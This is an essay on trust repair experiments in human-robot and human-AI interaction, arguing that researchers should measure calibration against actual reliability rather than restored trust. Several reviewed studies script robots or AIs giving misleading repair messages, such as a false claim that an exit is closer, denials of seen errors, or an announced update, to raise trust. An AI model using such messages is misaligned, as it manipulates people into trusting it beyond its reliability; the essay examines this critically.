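# Measuring calibration rather than trust level in trust repair experiments

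## What a trust repair experiment measures

Trust repair is the attempt to win back a person's trust after a failure has lowered it. Psychologists first studied it between people, and in the past decade or so researchers in human–robot interaction have studied it between people and machines. In these experiments, a robot or AI system makes a mistake and then apologises, denies the mistake, explains it or promises to do better, and the researchers record whether people trust it again. Designers want to know because robots will keep making mistakes. But whether a rise in trust is good depends on how often the system is right, which a trust rating does not measure.

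### Trust, reliance and reliability

Much of this literature takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or acting on its advice. People tend to rely on what they trust, but Lee and See distinguish the two because other factors also affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Some studies measure compliance, the share of a system's instructions or recommendations, correct or not, that a person follows.

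Suppose a driver uses a navigation app to get to work. The driver's trust is the expectation that the app will get them there on time when traffic is uncertain and being late has consequences. Reliance is taking the route the app suggests. If the driver takes it on 15 of 20 mornings, compliance is 75 percent, even if some of those routes were bad. The app's reliability is how often its route gets the driver there on time, for example four mornings in five on weekdays without snow. That figure could be quite different in a blizzard, so reliability should be reported with the conditions under which it was measured.

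Calibration is the match between how reliable the driver thinks the app is and how reliable it actually is. If the app is right about 80 percent of the time, a driver who thinks so is well calibrated, one who thinks it is right 95 percent of the time overtrusts it, and one who thinks 50 percent undertrusts it. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but later authors mostly use "undertrust".) Both errors have occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

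Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by accident, as when a driver correctly puts the app at 80 percent because it has a soothing voice. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) therefore also considers what causes the trust. It defines a system as trustworthy if it can keep some stated "contract", such as giving correct predictions, and a person's trust as warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. Its example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. An experiment can test for this by measuring trust before and after changing how well the system performs.

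### The usual sequence

In a typical trust repair experiment, the system first does its job while people form a baseline level of trust in it. The system then fails in a way the experimenters have scripted, people receive a repair message, and the experimenters take a last measurement. Researchers call the failure a trust violation, meaning any act by the system that lowers a person's trust in it.

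*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) followed this sequence with 30 participants and a four-legged robot. In the delivery task, participants built a small wall from foam bricks and used a web application to send the robot for the bricks they lacked. In the counting task, the robot went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left, and participants used that number in a short digital task. When the robot succeeded, it showed a "glad" face and gave a brief confirmation. When it failed, it showed a "sad" face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Participants repeatedly filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire and chose whether to delegate to the robot again. Success raised trust and failure cut it sharply. The apology restored 44 percent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the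 counting task.

A natural way to compute a percentage of this kind is to divide the trust regained by the trust lost:

recovery = (trust after the message − trust after the failure) ÷ (trust before the failure − trust after the failure)

If trust stood at 80 points before the failure, 50 after it and 63 after the apology, recovery is 13 ÷ 30, or about 43 percent. Every term in the formula is a trust score, so the percentage would be the same whether the robot was right nine times in ten or one time in ten. The total can also hide which kind of trust recovered. Naderi and colleagues observed most of the recovery in questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while items about competence recovered only partly.

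On this scale 100 percent means a return to baseline trust, and it is easy to treat that as the target. *When Robots Say No* (2025) does so in describing an earlier experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, reporting that no repair strategy brought trust back to its level before the violation. The robot in that experiment kept making mistakes, and the paper suggests that there may not have been time to repair trust before the next one. Another possibility is that a robot that keeps failing deserves less trust than people gave it before they saw it fail, in which case the participants whose trust stayed lower were correct.

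Some designs have no baseline. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned online experiment in a simulated warehouse, where a robot presents numbered boxes and participants confirm or reject each one. The robot will either deliver a box late, which loses a few points, or fetch the wrong box, which loses more. It will then apologise plainly or with humour. The 160 participants, 40 for each combination of error and apology, will rate their trust and their "trust recovery" on seven-point scales. The survey beforehand covers demographics and personality, and every participant gets an apology. The experiment can therefore show whether the humorous apology gets higher ratings than the plain one, and whether that depends on how bad the error was, but not whether either works better than no apology.

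Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, note that most studies compare strategies by measuring trust only after the repair, and they recommend measuring it before and after. It is also unclear how much trust a simulator task involves. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to risk something, and losing points in a simulator is only a small risk.

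### The four messages

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed 22 studies of human–robot interaction (HRI) and sorted most of the messages into four types. The sample sentences are theirs.

| Message | What it does | Sample sentence | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses remorse and admits fault, openly or by implication | "I'm sorry I did that" | 12 |
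| Denial | Rejects blame and points to some outside cause | "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened" | 5 |
| Explanation | Gives the reasons for the failure | "I see, my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object" | 5 |
| Promise | Declares good intentions about future acts | "I promise I'll do this correctly next time" | 3 |

Experimenters often combine repair strategies. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a delivery robot gave a short explanation (it had mixed up the room numbers), a long explanation, a denial, or an apology with a promise. In one of the long explanations, the robot blamed a smudge on its cameras and added, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again."

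The four types differ in what they imply about the system's reliability. A bare apology implies very little, because a robot that apologizes may be just as likely to fail again. The sentence about the lens is a factual claim. If it is true, the failed delivery is poor evidence about the next one, and people have good reason to trust the robot more than they did before hearing it. A promise is a claim about future performance without evidence. A denial implies that people should disregard the failure they have just seen, which they should do only if something else caused it.

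In a scripted experiment, the experimenters decide whether these claims are true, because they write the sentence about the lens and also program the deliveries that follow. If the robot then works without fault, the explanation was accurate for all practical purposes. If it keeps failing at the old rate, participants who believed the explanation were misled, but a study that ends with the trust questionnaire will count their trust as a successful repair.

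### Two definitions of repair

Pak and Rovira define trust repair as an act by an autonomous system to increase a person's trust after a violation has lowered it. Any increase counts under this definition, and when they tabulate earlier studies, they mark a repair as successful if trust went up. Their table doesn't record how much trust the system deserved. The definition suits their theory, which treats repair as a form of persuasion. A message can persuade because it gives information about the error that the listener thinks through, or because it makes an emotional appeal that the listener accepts at face value. They expect the first kind of change to last longer, but a false message could produce either kind.

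They write in their conclusion that repair should raise trust that a failure has momentarily lowered, and that the purpose is accurate calibration rather than the highest possible level of trust. However, their test of success does not include calibration.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) defines trust repair by its purpose, which is to reduce undertrust, and uses "dampening" for reducing overtrust. A later paper by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, shows both on a graph with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, so that calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Dampening moves a person down towards the diagonal and repair moves a person up towards it, so under these definitions a message that raises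 the trust of someone already on or above the diagonal does not count as repair.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) lists the methods that the 2020 theory recommends for dampening trust: showing people examples of failure, giving them the system's performance history, sounding alarms that indicate how likely a fault is, and telling them about the system's limits. The survey also explains that raising trust makes people less likely to reject a system that is right but doesn't help them spot when it is wrong. Lowering trust across the board makes people turn down good advice along with bad.

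The definition determines which results count as successes. Suppose the navigation app sends the driver to a closed bridge and then displays a message. Its reliability stays at 80 percent throughout. The first column gives the driver's estimate of that reliability before the failure, after it, and after the message.

| Driver's estimate | Did trust rise after the message? | Did it return to baseline? | Did it move closer to 80 percent? |
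|---|---|---|---|
| 80 → 50 → 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 95 → 80 → 95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95 → 60 → 80 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95 → 90 → 80 | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, the driver overreacted. An app that is right four times in five will fail about one morning a week, so a single failure is no reason for trust to drop to 50 percent, and the message corrected the overreaction. In the second row, the failure had already corrected the driver's overtrust, and the message undid that correction. This counts as a repair under Pak and Rovira's definition but not under de Visser and colleagues'. The third row looks like a partial failure when measured against baseline trust, though the driver's trust ends up exactly where it should be. The message in the last row, which might have been a frank warning that the app often misses bridge closures, failed to repair trust but succeeded in dampening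 it.

Papers that use the language of calibration may still report the level of trust. Naderi and colleagues describe repair and dampening as two ways of keeping trust calibrated, but their main result is the percentage of trust recovered. This is partly because a score of five on a seven-point trust scale doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate, whereas the driver's estimates are in the same units as the app's reliability and can be compared with it directly. Researchers who want to make that comparison have to collect more than the usual questionnaire data.

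Without it, the first two drivers look alike. Both lost trust after the closed bridge and regained all of it after the message, so both would count as 100 percent recovery. One now has an accurate view of the app, while the other will be late more often than they expect. To tell them apart, an experiment has to measure whether trust after the repair matches the system's reliability.

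## Experiments that count restored trust or compliance as success

Many researchers count a rise in trust ratings or compliance after the repair message as success. They do not compare trust with the system's accuracy, even though they set that accuracy themselves.

### An AI that really did improve

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, recruited 300 people online to classify pictures with a simulated AI. "Complementary expertise" here means that the person knows some of the material and has to rely on the AI for the rest. Half of the participants classified animals and half classified shapes. Some pictures were easy, such as a cat or a circle. Others showed animals that few people can name, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented and named, such as "Scleratice".

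In each trial the participant looked at a picture, waited three seconds for the AI's label, and said whether the label was accurate and how confident they were. Nobody told them whether they were right. On familiar pictures they could check the AI for themselves, and they judged its labels correctly 99.7 percent of the time for shapes and 90 percent for animals, but on unfamiliar pictures they did no better than chance.

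The 30 trials fell into three phases of ten. The AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first phase, 20 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. After each phase, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Between the second and third phases, four of the five groups each received a different message from the AI. It apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, or announced that engineers had updated its underlying model. A six-second pause followed the announcement to make the update look real. The fifth group received no message. Each group had 30 participants per task.

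Pareek and colleagues describe the AI's errors inconsistently. They write that in the first and third phases the AI made its "sole mistake" on trial 7, but an accuracy of 80 percent over ten trials means two mistakes. They were probably counting only the mistakes that participants could see. Familiar and unfamiliar pictures apparently alternated, starting with a familiar one, so trial 7 would have shown a familiar picture, and participants would not have noticed a second mistake on an unfamiliar one. One participant did complain that the AI apologised and then got a cow wrong. On this reading, the AI was right about four of the five pictures of each kind. If it made only one mistake in ten trials, its accuracy was 90 percent in both phases, and the phases are still comparable.

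Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task when the AI began to get four out of five answers wrong. In the third phase, the AI was equally accurate for everyone, but trust depended on the message participants had received. Trust rose above its first-phase level after the announcement of a model update, recovered only partly without a message, and stayed close to its second-phase level after a denial.

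Adjusted for earlier trust, the update group's final trust was about 0.7 points higher than the no-message group's in both tasks, and about one point higher than the denial group's. The promise group's trust was roughly the same as the no-message group's. The apology group came second, but the only significant difference Pareek and colleagues report for it is with the denial group.

In this experiment, the AI's accuracy always rose from 20 to 80 percent right after the message, so participants who believed the promise or the update were correct. Sceptics were wrong, including one who said of the promise that "just because it said it would do better didn't mean that it would." The design cannot show what happens when an AI announces an update but stays at 20 percent accuracy. A false promise may well have a different effect, since *Robot Broken Promise* (2023) reports that a robot lost more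 trust by making a promise and breaking it than by giving a general apology.

It is also unclear whether the messages changed what people did. Pareek and colleagues recorded every acceptance and rejection of a label, and found that the odds of accepting a label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just labeled a familiar one correctly. They did not break this analysis down by message, so the evidence that the model update succeeded comes only from questionnaires.

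### An apology without a second attempt

Pareek and colleagues at least took their last measurement after the AI had labelled ten more pictures. In the brick-delivery experiment by Naderi and colleagues, people rated their trust after the apology but before the robot had performed any better.

Trust averaged 65.3 out of 100 after participants read a short document about the robot but before they worked with it. It rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery, fell to 57.0 after a failed one, and returned to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face, apologized and asked for another chance. The robot did nothing else between the last two ratings. Every participant saw the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have recovered without it, for instance because the irritation wore off.

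The reported recovery of 44 percent is measured against the 76.5 points reached after participants watched a single successful delivery. From that level, they lost 19.5 points and regained 8.6 after the apology. Measured against the starting level of 65.3 points, which participants had formed by reading a document, the loss was only 8.3 points, and the same apology recovered 104 percent of it. For the counting task, the same change of baseline raises the recovery from 38 to 69 percent. Whether the apology worked partly or completely therefore depends on which earlier level it was supposed to restore.

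This study could have roughly compared its questionnaire answers with the robot's record, because each answer corresponds to a range of percentages. Agreeing that the robot is reliable, for example, means that it behaves reliably 61 to 80 percent of the time. After the apology in the delivery task, the items about competence and consistency averaged in the low 60s. By then the robot had made one good delivery and one bad one. Two deliveries are far too few to establish how reliable a robot is, which is a reason to run more before asking whether trust has recovered.

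Participants' decisions followed the robot's record more closely than its apologies. After one failure, 90 percent would have given the robot another chance at a similar task. That fell to 63 percent after a second failure and a second apology. Some of those who would not give it another chance pointed out that it had made two errors in two simple tasks.

Kim and colleagues are planning an experiment on humorous apologies that will also end with trust ratings. They expect humour to help after a small error and to lose its advantage, or even backfire, after a serious one. They do not plan to compare the ratings with how often the simulated robot is right.

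### Mixed results across 22 studies

Even when raised trust counts as success, repair messages work only some of the time. In their 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert sorted the findings on robots by type of message. The table counts only studies with a clear result and excludes those in which the effect depended on something else, such as the timing of the message.

| Message | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust |
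|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Esterwood and Robert suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Some robots made worse errors than others, and explanations work less well after severe errors. Some participants could also see more clearly what had gone wrong. Denial worked in the study that described the failure in audio recordings, but not in the one that showed it on video. The recordings may have left more doubt about who was at fault. If so, denials work best on people who can't easily judge whether they are true.

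The robots may also have deserved different amounts of trust, but the counts contain no information about that. Of the 22 studies, 19 measured trust or related behaviour, such as compliance. Only two measured performance, such as how long the task took and how well the person or team did it.

This makes even the one damaging apology hard to judge. Esterwood and Robert explain in *Having the Right Attitude*, a second paper from 2022, that the apology lowered people's ratings of the robot's performance and left their ratings of its integrity unchanged. That is the worst result in the table by the usual standard, but if the robot was bad at its job, the apology may have made people's view of it more accurate.

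### Following a robot out of a building

Other researchers look at what people do. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, built a virtual office in which a robot guided online participants to a meeting room. It took some straight there and led others on a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, but participants could also use a marked exit about the same distance away or go back the way they had come in.

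In the emergency, 71 percent of the participants whom the robot had taken straight to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24 percent of those it had led on a detour. The researchers then tried to repair trust after the detour. For some participants, the robot apologised or promised to be a better guide as soon as they reached the meeting room, and neither message made a significant difference. For others, it apologised, promised, or claimed "This exit is closer" during the alarm. All three messages raised the share who followed to about the level seen without a detour. An empty speech bubble did not have this effect, so the messages did not work merely by attracting attention.

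Robinette and colleagues think that a promise to do better "this time" may be more persuasive than one about a "next time" that might never come. A follow-up, *When should a robot apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018), again found that a delayed message worked better than an early one. Esterwood and Robert's review mistakenly reports that both studies found prompt messages work better.

The analysis covers 319 people. The researchers excluded 29 percent of the otherwise valid responses because those participants could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply to people who noticed what the robot said.

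This experiment measured success by whether participants followed the robot, but following it did them little good, since 144 of the 149 who ignored it found another way out. The claim that the robot's exit was closer was not really true, as Robinette and colleagues point out, and participants did not check it. The claim still counts as a successful repair because people followed the robot, and the same data would have supported that conclusion even if the unmarked exit had led into the fire.

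*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment with a physical robot, artificial smoke and fire alarms. The 26 participants saw how the robot behaved in an ordinary task and then had to decide whether to follow it in the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that "the only method we found to convince participants not to follow the robot" was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

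The two experiments point to opposite problems. In the virtual office, a single detour made most people abandon the robot, and only a well-timed message brought them back. With a physical robot and artificial smoke, people followed the robot despite its earlier errors, and the researchers had trouble getting them to stop. The participants may have guessed they were in no danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Still, a designer who had read only about the first experiment would add an apology to a robot that people might already be too willing to follow.

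### A promise in the kitchen

Karli, Cao and Huang (2023), in *What If It Is Wrong*, measured both trust and compliance with wrong instructions. Each participant prepared two recipes in a mock kitchen while a robot arm passed them the ingredients. The robot was a supervisor that gave step-by-step instructions for some participants, and a subordinate that waited for requests for the rest. In each recipe, it passed a wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage, before handing over the right one.

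In the first recipe, the robot did not comment on its error. In the second, it admitted the mistake after three seconds, then either promised to improve ("I will make sure to do better next time") or explained the error ("My vision system sometimes has problems identifying same color food items"). On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose 9.15 points from the first recipe to the second among people who heard the promise, and 4.47 points among those who heard the explanation. Since the recipe without a comment always came first, growing familiarity with the robot may account for some of both increases, but it would not explain the difference between the two messages.

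Karli and colleagues conclude that a promise repairs trust better than an explanation. But the robot made one error per recipe throughout, so nothing in its record justified a nine-point rise in trust. The explanation included a useful warning that the robot might confuse ingredients of the same colour again. People who took the warning seriously had good reason to be more careful with the robot, so a smaller increase in trust may have been the better response. The promise gave no information about when to expect the next error, and the experiment ended before the robot could keep or break it.

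The compliance results are worrying for a different reason. People started to cook with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of the 35 trials with the subordinate robot. Four of the nine people had not noticed the error. The other five had noticed it and said so, but used the wrong ingredient anyway.

The promises did not cause this, because eight of the nine cases occurred in the first recipe, when the robot said nothing about its error. That is eight of the 15 people who worked with the supervisor robot, compared with one in the second recipe. Karli and colleagues think the number fell because the robot admitted its error promptly, while people were still wondering what to do with the mushroom. People may also have paid more attention the second time because they had already caught the robot in an error. If an experiment counted every followed instruction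 as a sign of restored trust, these people would have scored lower for paying attention.

### When ratings and reliance differ

From the first recipe to the second, trust ratings rose but compliance with wrong instructions fell. In the virtual office, ratings and behaviour had moved together. After the detour, the share of people who followed the robot fell from 71 to 24 percent, and the share who said they had trusted it fell from 66 to 21 percent. Robinette and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.745) between reported trust and behaviour in earlier work, so they concentrated on behaviour.

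How much people say they trust a system may differ from how much they rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but they may also rely on it to save time. A person in a hurry can accept an AI's advice even if they would rate the AI poorly on a questionnaire.

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that people followed advice from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and had undesired effects on others. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck and colleagues, 2023), an earlier outline of the project, describes the planned game. One player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner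 either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the player receives advice from an expert or an AI, based on the partner's past behavior.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, cite this experiment as evidence that reliance falls less than trust ratings after an AI makes errors. If people give an AI lower trust ratings but keep accepting its advice, a trust repair message that restores the ratings changes something that had little effect on their behaviour. It might also remove the last sign that they had noticed the errors.

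The evidence for this claim is weak, however. According to the 2023 outline, players receive advice only once and have no earlier experience of it, so they could not have seen the AI fail before deciding whether to rely on it. The final experiment may have had a different design. Until someone reports both the fall in ratings and the fall in reliance, it is safer to treat the comparison as Fike and colleagues' interpretation of the study. Klingbeil and colleagues' own conclusion, that people rely on AI advice too much, does not depend on that comparison.

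Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI decision support in which people faced some risk or conflicting information. As far as they could tell, none included a formal analysis of calibration, such as a comparison between people's forecasts of the AI's accuracy and its actual accuracy. They counted only one study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, that deliberately exposed people to AI errors. They conclude that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. Six studies are too few to show how often calibration analysis is omitted, and the review was not meant to be comprehensive. But Fike and colleagues, who searched the literature on AI advice, and Esterwood and Robert, who searched the literature on robots, both found many measurements of trust and few of whether it was justified.

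### Is the earlier level the right target?

Treating a return to baseline as full recovery assumes that people trusted the system by the right amount before it failed. They often had little evidence to judge it by. In the virtual office, 71 percent of participants followed the robot past a marked emergency exit after it had guided them to a meeting room just once. Guiding someone to a meeting is poor evidence that a robot knows the best way out of a burning building. The detour made people more cautious, which perhaps they should have been from the start.

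Baseline trust also depends on the person. Before the experiment, Pareek and colleagues asked participants how much they tended to trust automation in general. For every additional point on that five-point scale, trust in the AI after the first phase was about two thirds of a point higher. Because everyone had worked with an AI of the same accuracy, those first ratings could not all have been right as judgements of accuracy. A message that restored each person's initial trust would leave people who tend to trust automation relying on the AI's accuracy too much, and more suspicious people too little.

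In the third and final phase of Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI was equally accurate for people who had read about a model update and those who had read a denial, yet their trust differed by about a point on a seven-point scale. Pareek and colleagues take this as proof that trust does not depend on perceived accuracy alone. But if a given accuracy deserves a given level of trust, the difference also means that at least one group trusted the AI too much or too little.

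The trust ratings cannot show which group was wrong. Trust ended up higher after the model update than in the first phase, although the AI was no more accurate. Either people underrated the AI at first or they overrated it at the end. Weighing all 30 trials equally would put the AI's accuracy at 60 percent, so the whole record gave them no obvious reason for greater confidence.

A trust questionnaire measures more than beliefs about accuracy. Several participants thought the AI was being deceptive when it denied errors they had seen. They could have known that it was now right most of the time and still have given it a low score for honesty. The difference in trust would then partly reflect a real difference between an AI that admits its mistakes and one that does not. To check this, the researchers would have had to ask participants how many of the next ten labels they expected to be right.

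### The case for restoring trust

Restoring trust after a system fails can still be worthwhile, because a failure can make people trust the system too little, and a good system that nobody uses benefits no one. The 2025 paper on overreliance notes that people who have developed algorithm aversion ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. On this view, a message that brings them back corrects an error, and researchers are right to look for one that works.

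Pareek and colleagues' experiment offers some support. In the group without a message, trust remained below its original level even though the AI was performing as well as it had at the start. One participant felt that after its mistakes the AI "has to re-earn my trust". This group may have been too cautious, though their caution is understandable after a phase in which the AI was wrong eight times out of ten.

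The denial group is a clearer case, because its members trusted the AI at 80 percent accuracy about as much as participants had trusted it at 20 percent. A level of trust that is right for an AI that is usually wrong is presumably too low for one that is usually right. Some of the shortfall in trust may be a fair penalty for the denial, but the group's trust did not reflect how accurate the AI's answers had become.

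Simple arithmetic shows what such caution can cost. Participants could not tell right labels from wrong ones on the unfamiliar pictures. Suppose that a person accepts a share *f* of those labels, more or less at random, and that the AI is right with probability *a*. The person judges a label correctly by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one:

share of correct judgements = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)

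If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, someone who accepts half of its labels will judge 50 percent of them correctly. If a message persuades that person to accept 90 percent, the figure rises to 74 percent. The person does better only by accepting more labels from an AI that is usually right, without learning anything about animals or shapes or getting better at spotting errors.

The benefits may be larger outside the laboratory. An evacuation robot that can show people the safest way out will save few of them if three quarters ignore it because it earlier took a detour on the way to a meeting. Where mistakes do little harm, it can make sense to keep using even a mediocre robot. Participants in the brick-delivery experiment argued that imperfect help is still worth having because carrying materials is hard work, and that the robot can correct a wrong delivery on its next trip. They could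 give the robot another chance after a failure without thinking it was very reliable.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), giving people explanations that supported the AI's advice when their trust was low reduced under-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. Measuring accuracy made it possible to check whether the extra reliance was beneficial.

Without such a check, the argument for restoring trust can also justify repairs that make people's judgements worse. Restoring trust was justified in the third phase of Pareek and colleagues' experiment because the AI had recovered. Had the AI stayed at 20 percent accuracy, a message that persuaded someone to accept 90 percent of its labels instead of half would have cut their share of correct judgements from 50 to 26 percent, and the trust questionnaire could have recorded the same successful repair.

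## Measures that compare trust with actual reliability

Researchers need to measure trust in the same unit as reliability to tell whether a recovery of trust is justified. They can do this by asking people to predict how often the system will be right.

### Why a rating is not a percentage

Suppose a person rates their trust in a system as 5 on a seven-point scale, and the system is right 70 percent of the time. A researcher could compare the two by converting the scale so that 1 becomes 0 percent and 7 becomes 100 percent. The rating then becomes 67 percent, and the person seems to trust the system slightly too little. If the researcher instead divides 5 by 7, the rating becomes 71 percent, and the person seems to trust it slightly too much. The researcher cannot tell from the answer which conversion is right, because the question did not mention percentages.

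Converting trust ratings to percentages can be misleading, as data from Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) show. For *To Trust or Distrust AI*, they had 1,485 people watch short videos of AI systems. In one video, a chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. Viewers' trust in it averaged 4.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 60 percent when rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Taken literally, this rating would mean that viewers underestimated a chatbot that had made no mistakes by 40 points. More likely, they were reluctant to choose the top of the scale, labelled "extremely", after watching it answer a few easy questions.

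Some researchers rescale trust ratings to compare them directly with reliability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK assess an AI that classifies skin lesions. They rescaled the average score on a five-point trust questionnaire to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how far scores lay from the AI's accuracy and other benchmarks. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) consider such direct comparisons impossible because trust and capability lie on different scales.

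### What trust questionnaires can show

Ratings are still useful for comparing how much people trust different systems. Scharowski and colleagues tested the most common trust questionnaire in AI research, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Each participant watched one trustworthy and one untrustworthy AI, either a chatbot or a self-driving car. The untrustworthy chatbot got simple facts wrong, and the untrustworthy car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Whether the AI was trustworthy accounted for 45 percent of the variation in trust scores, so the questionnaire can detect large differences. The study did not test whether the questionnaire can distinguish an AI that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right 80 percent of the time.

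Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fit their data better than a model with one score, though it still missed one of their criteria for a good fit. They also acknowledge that people may respond differently to negatively worded items regardless of content, which could make trust and distrust appear to be separate attitudes.

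If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide an incomplete repair. After an apology, a person might be as willing to use the system as before but more suspicious of it. That combination may be sensible. Visser and colleagues describe high trust together with high distrust as a relationship in which people pursue opportunities while monitoring the risks.

Trust scores also depend on the person, as they did in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the automation's reliability and people's general tendency to trust both predicted how much they trusted it after 40 trials.

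### Asking for a forecast

Researchers can avoid the conversion problem by asking for a forecast, such as "How many of the system's next ten answers will be right?" Someone who answers "eight" expects 80 percent accuracy, which researchers can compare directly with the system's record.

A forecast measures only how reliable people expect a system to be. It leaves out whether they think the system is honest or means well, and repair messages may mostly affect those beliefs. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Esterwood and Robert found that repair strategies generally did not change how capable people thought a robot was, but did improve their view of its benevolence and integrity. In such a case, a total trust score could rise while forecasts stayed the same. Researchers who collect both can see whether a message changed people's expectations or only their opinion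 of the robot's character.

It is less clear that people treat a forecast as a separate question. Ventura and colleagues showed participants 15 of an AI's predictions and had them use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each one and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The three answers were highly correlated, at 0.87 to 0.93. People may have trusted each prediction as far as they expected it to be accurate, which would be reasonable. Or they may have given one overall impression three times. Ventura and colleagues suspect that participants could not reliably tell the concepts apart without guidance. A question about the next ten answers might work better, since it is easier to picture than the "accuracy" of a single prediction.

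Payment can encourage participants to take the question seriously. Ventura and colleagues offered £1.50 to the 10% of participants who estimated the AI's accuracy best, which rewarded good judgement rather than high or low trust.

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales in an online game. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 percent of its pieces in time. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players report how much they trust Otto and themselves. The share of work they hand over is easy to compare with Otto's capability, but the two need not match, because a player who can keep up alone has no reason to give half the work to a robot that misses half its pieces.

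### The gap between forecast and reliability

The simplest measure of calibration is the difference between what a person expects and what the system delivers. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes calibrated trust in these terms, as the difference between a person's belief in a system's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness. With forecasts, there are two versions:

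signed gap = forecast − reliability

absolute gap = the size of the signed gap, ignoring its sign

A positive signed gap means overtrust and a negative one means undertrust. A study that averages gaps across people needs both the signed and the absolute gap. If half of a group forecasts 90 percent accuracy and the other half 30 percent for a system that is right 60 percent of the time, the average signed gap is zero, although everyone is off by 30 points.

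Now suppose a system is right 60 percent of the time throughout an experiment. It fails in front of a user and then apologises.

| | Before the failure | After the failure | After the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 85% | 45% | 80% |
| Reliability | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Signed gap | +25 | −15 | +20 |
| Absolute gap | 25 | 15 | 20 |

The failure lowered trust by 40 points and the apology raised it by 35, a recovery of 87.5 percent. Yet the apology also widened the absolute gap between trust and reliability from 15 to 20 points, turning moderate undertrust into somewhat larger overtrust. If the system's reliability had risen to 80 percent by the time of the apology, the same forecast would have left no gap.

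For the system that stayed at 60 percent reliability, a smaller recovery in trust would have left the user better calibrated. An apology that raised the forecast from 45 to 60 percent would have closed the gap completely while recovering only 37.5 percent of the lost trust. If the apology raised the forecast above 75 percent, a recovery of more than 75 percent, the user would have been better calibrated without it. The final gap of 20 points is still smaller than the 25-point gap before the failure, so an experiment with no measurement between the failure and the apology would find that calibration improved, even though the failure produced that improvement and the apology partly undid it.

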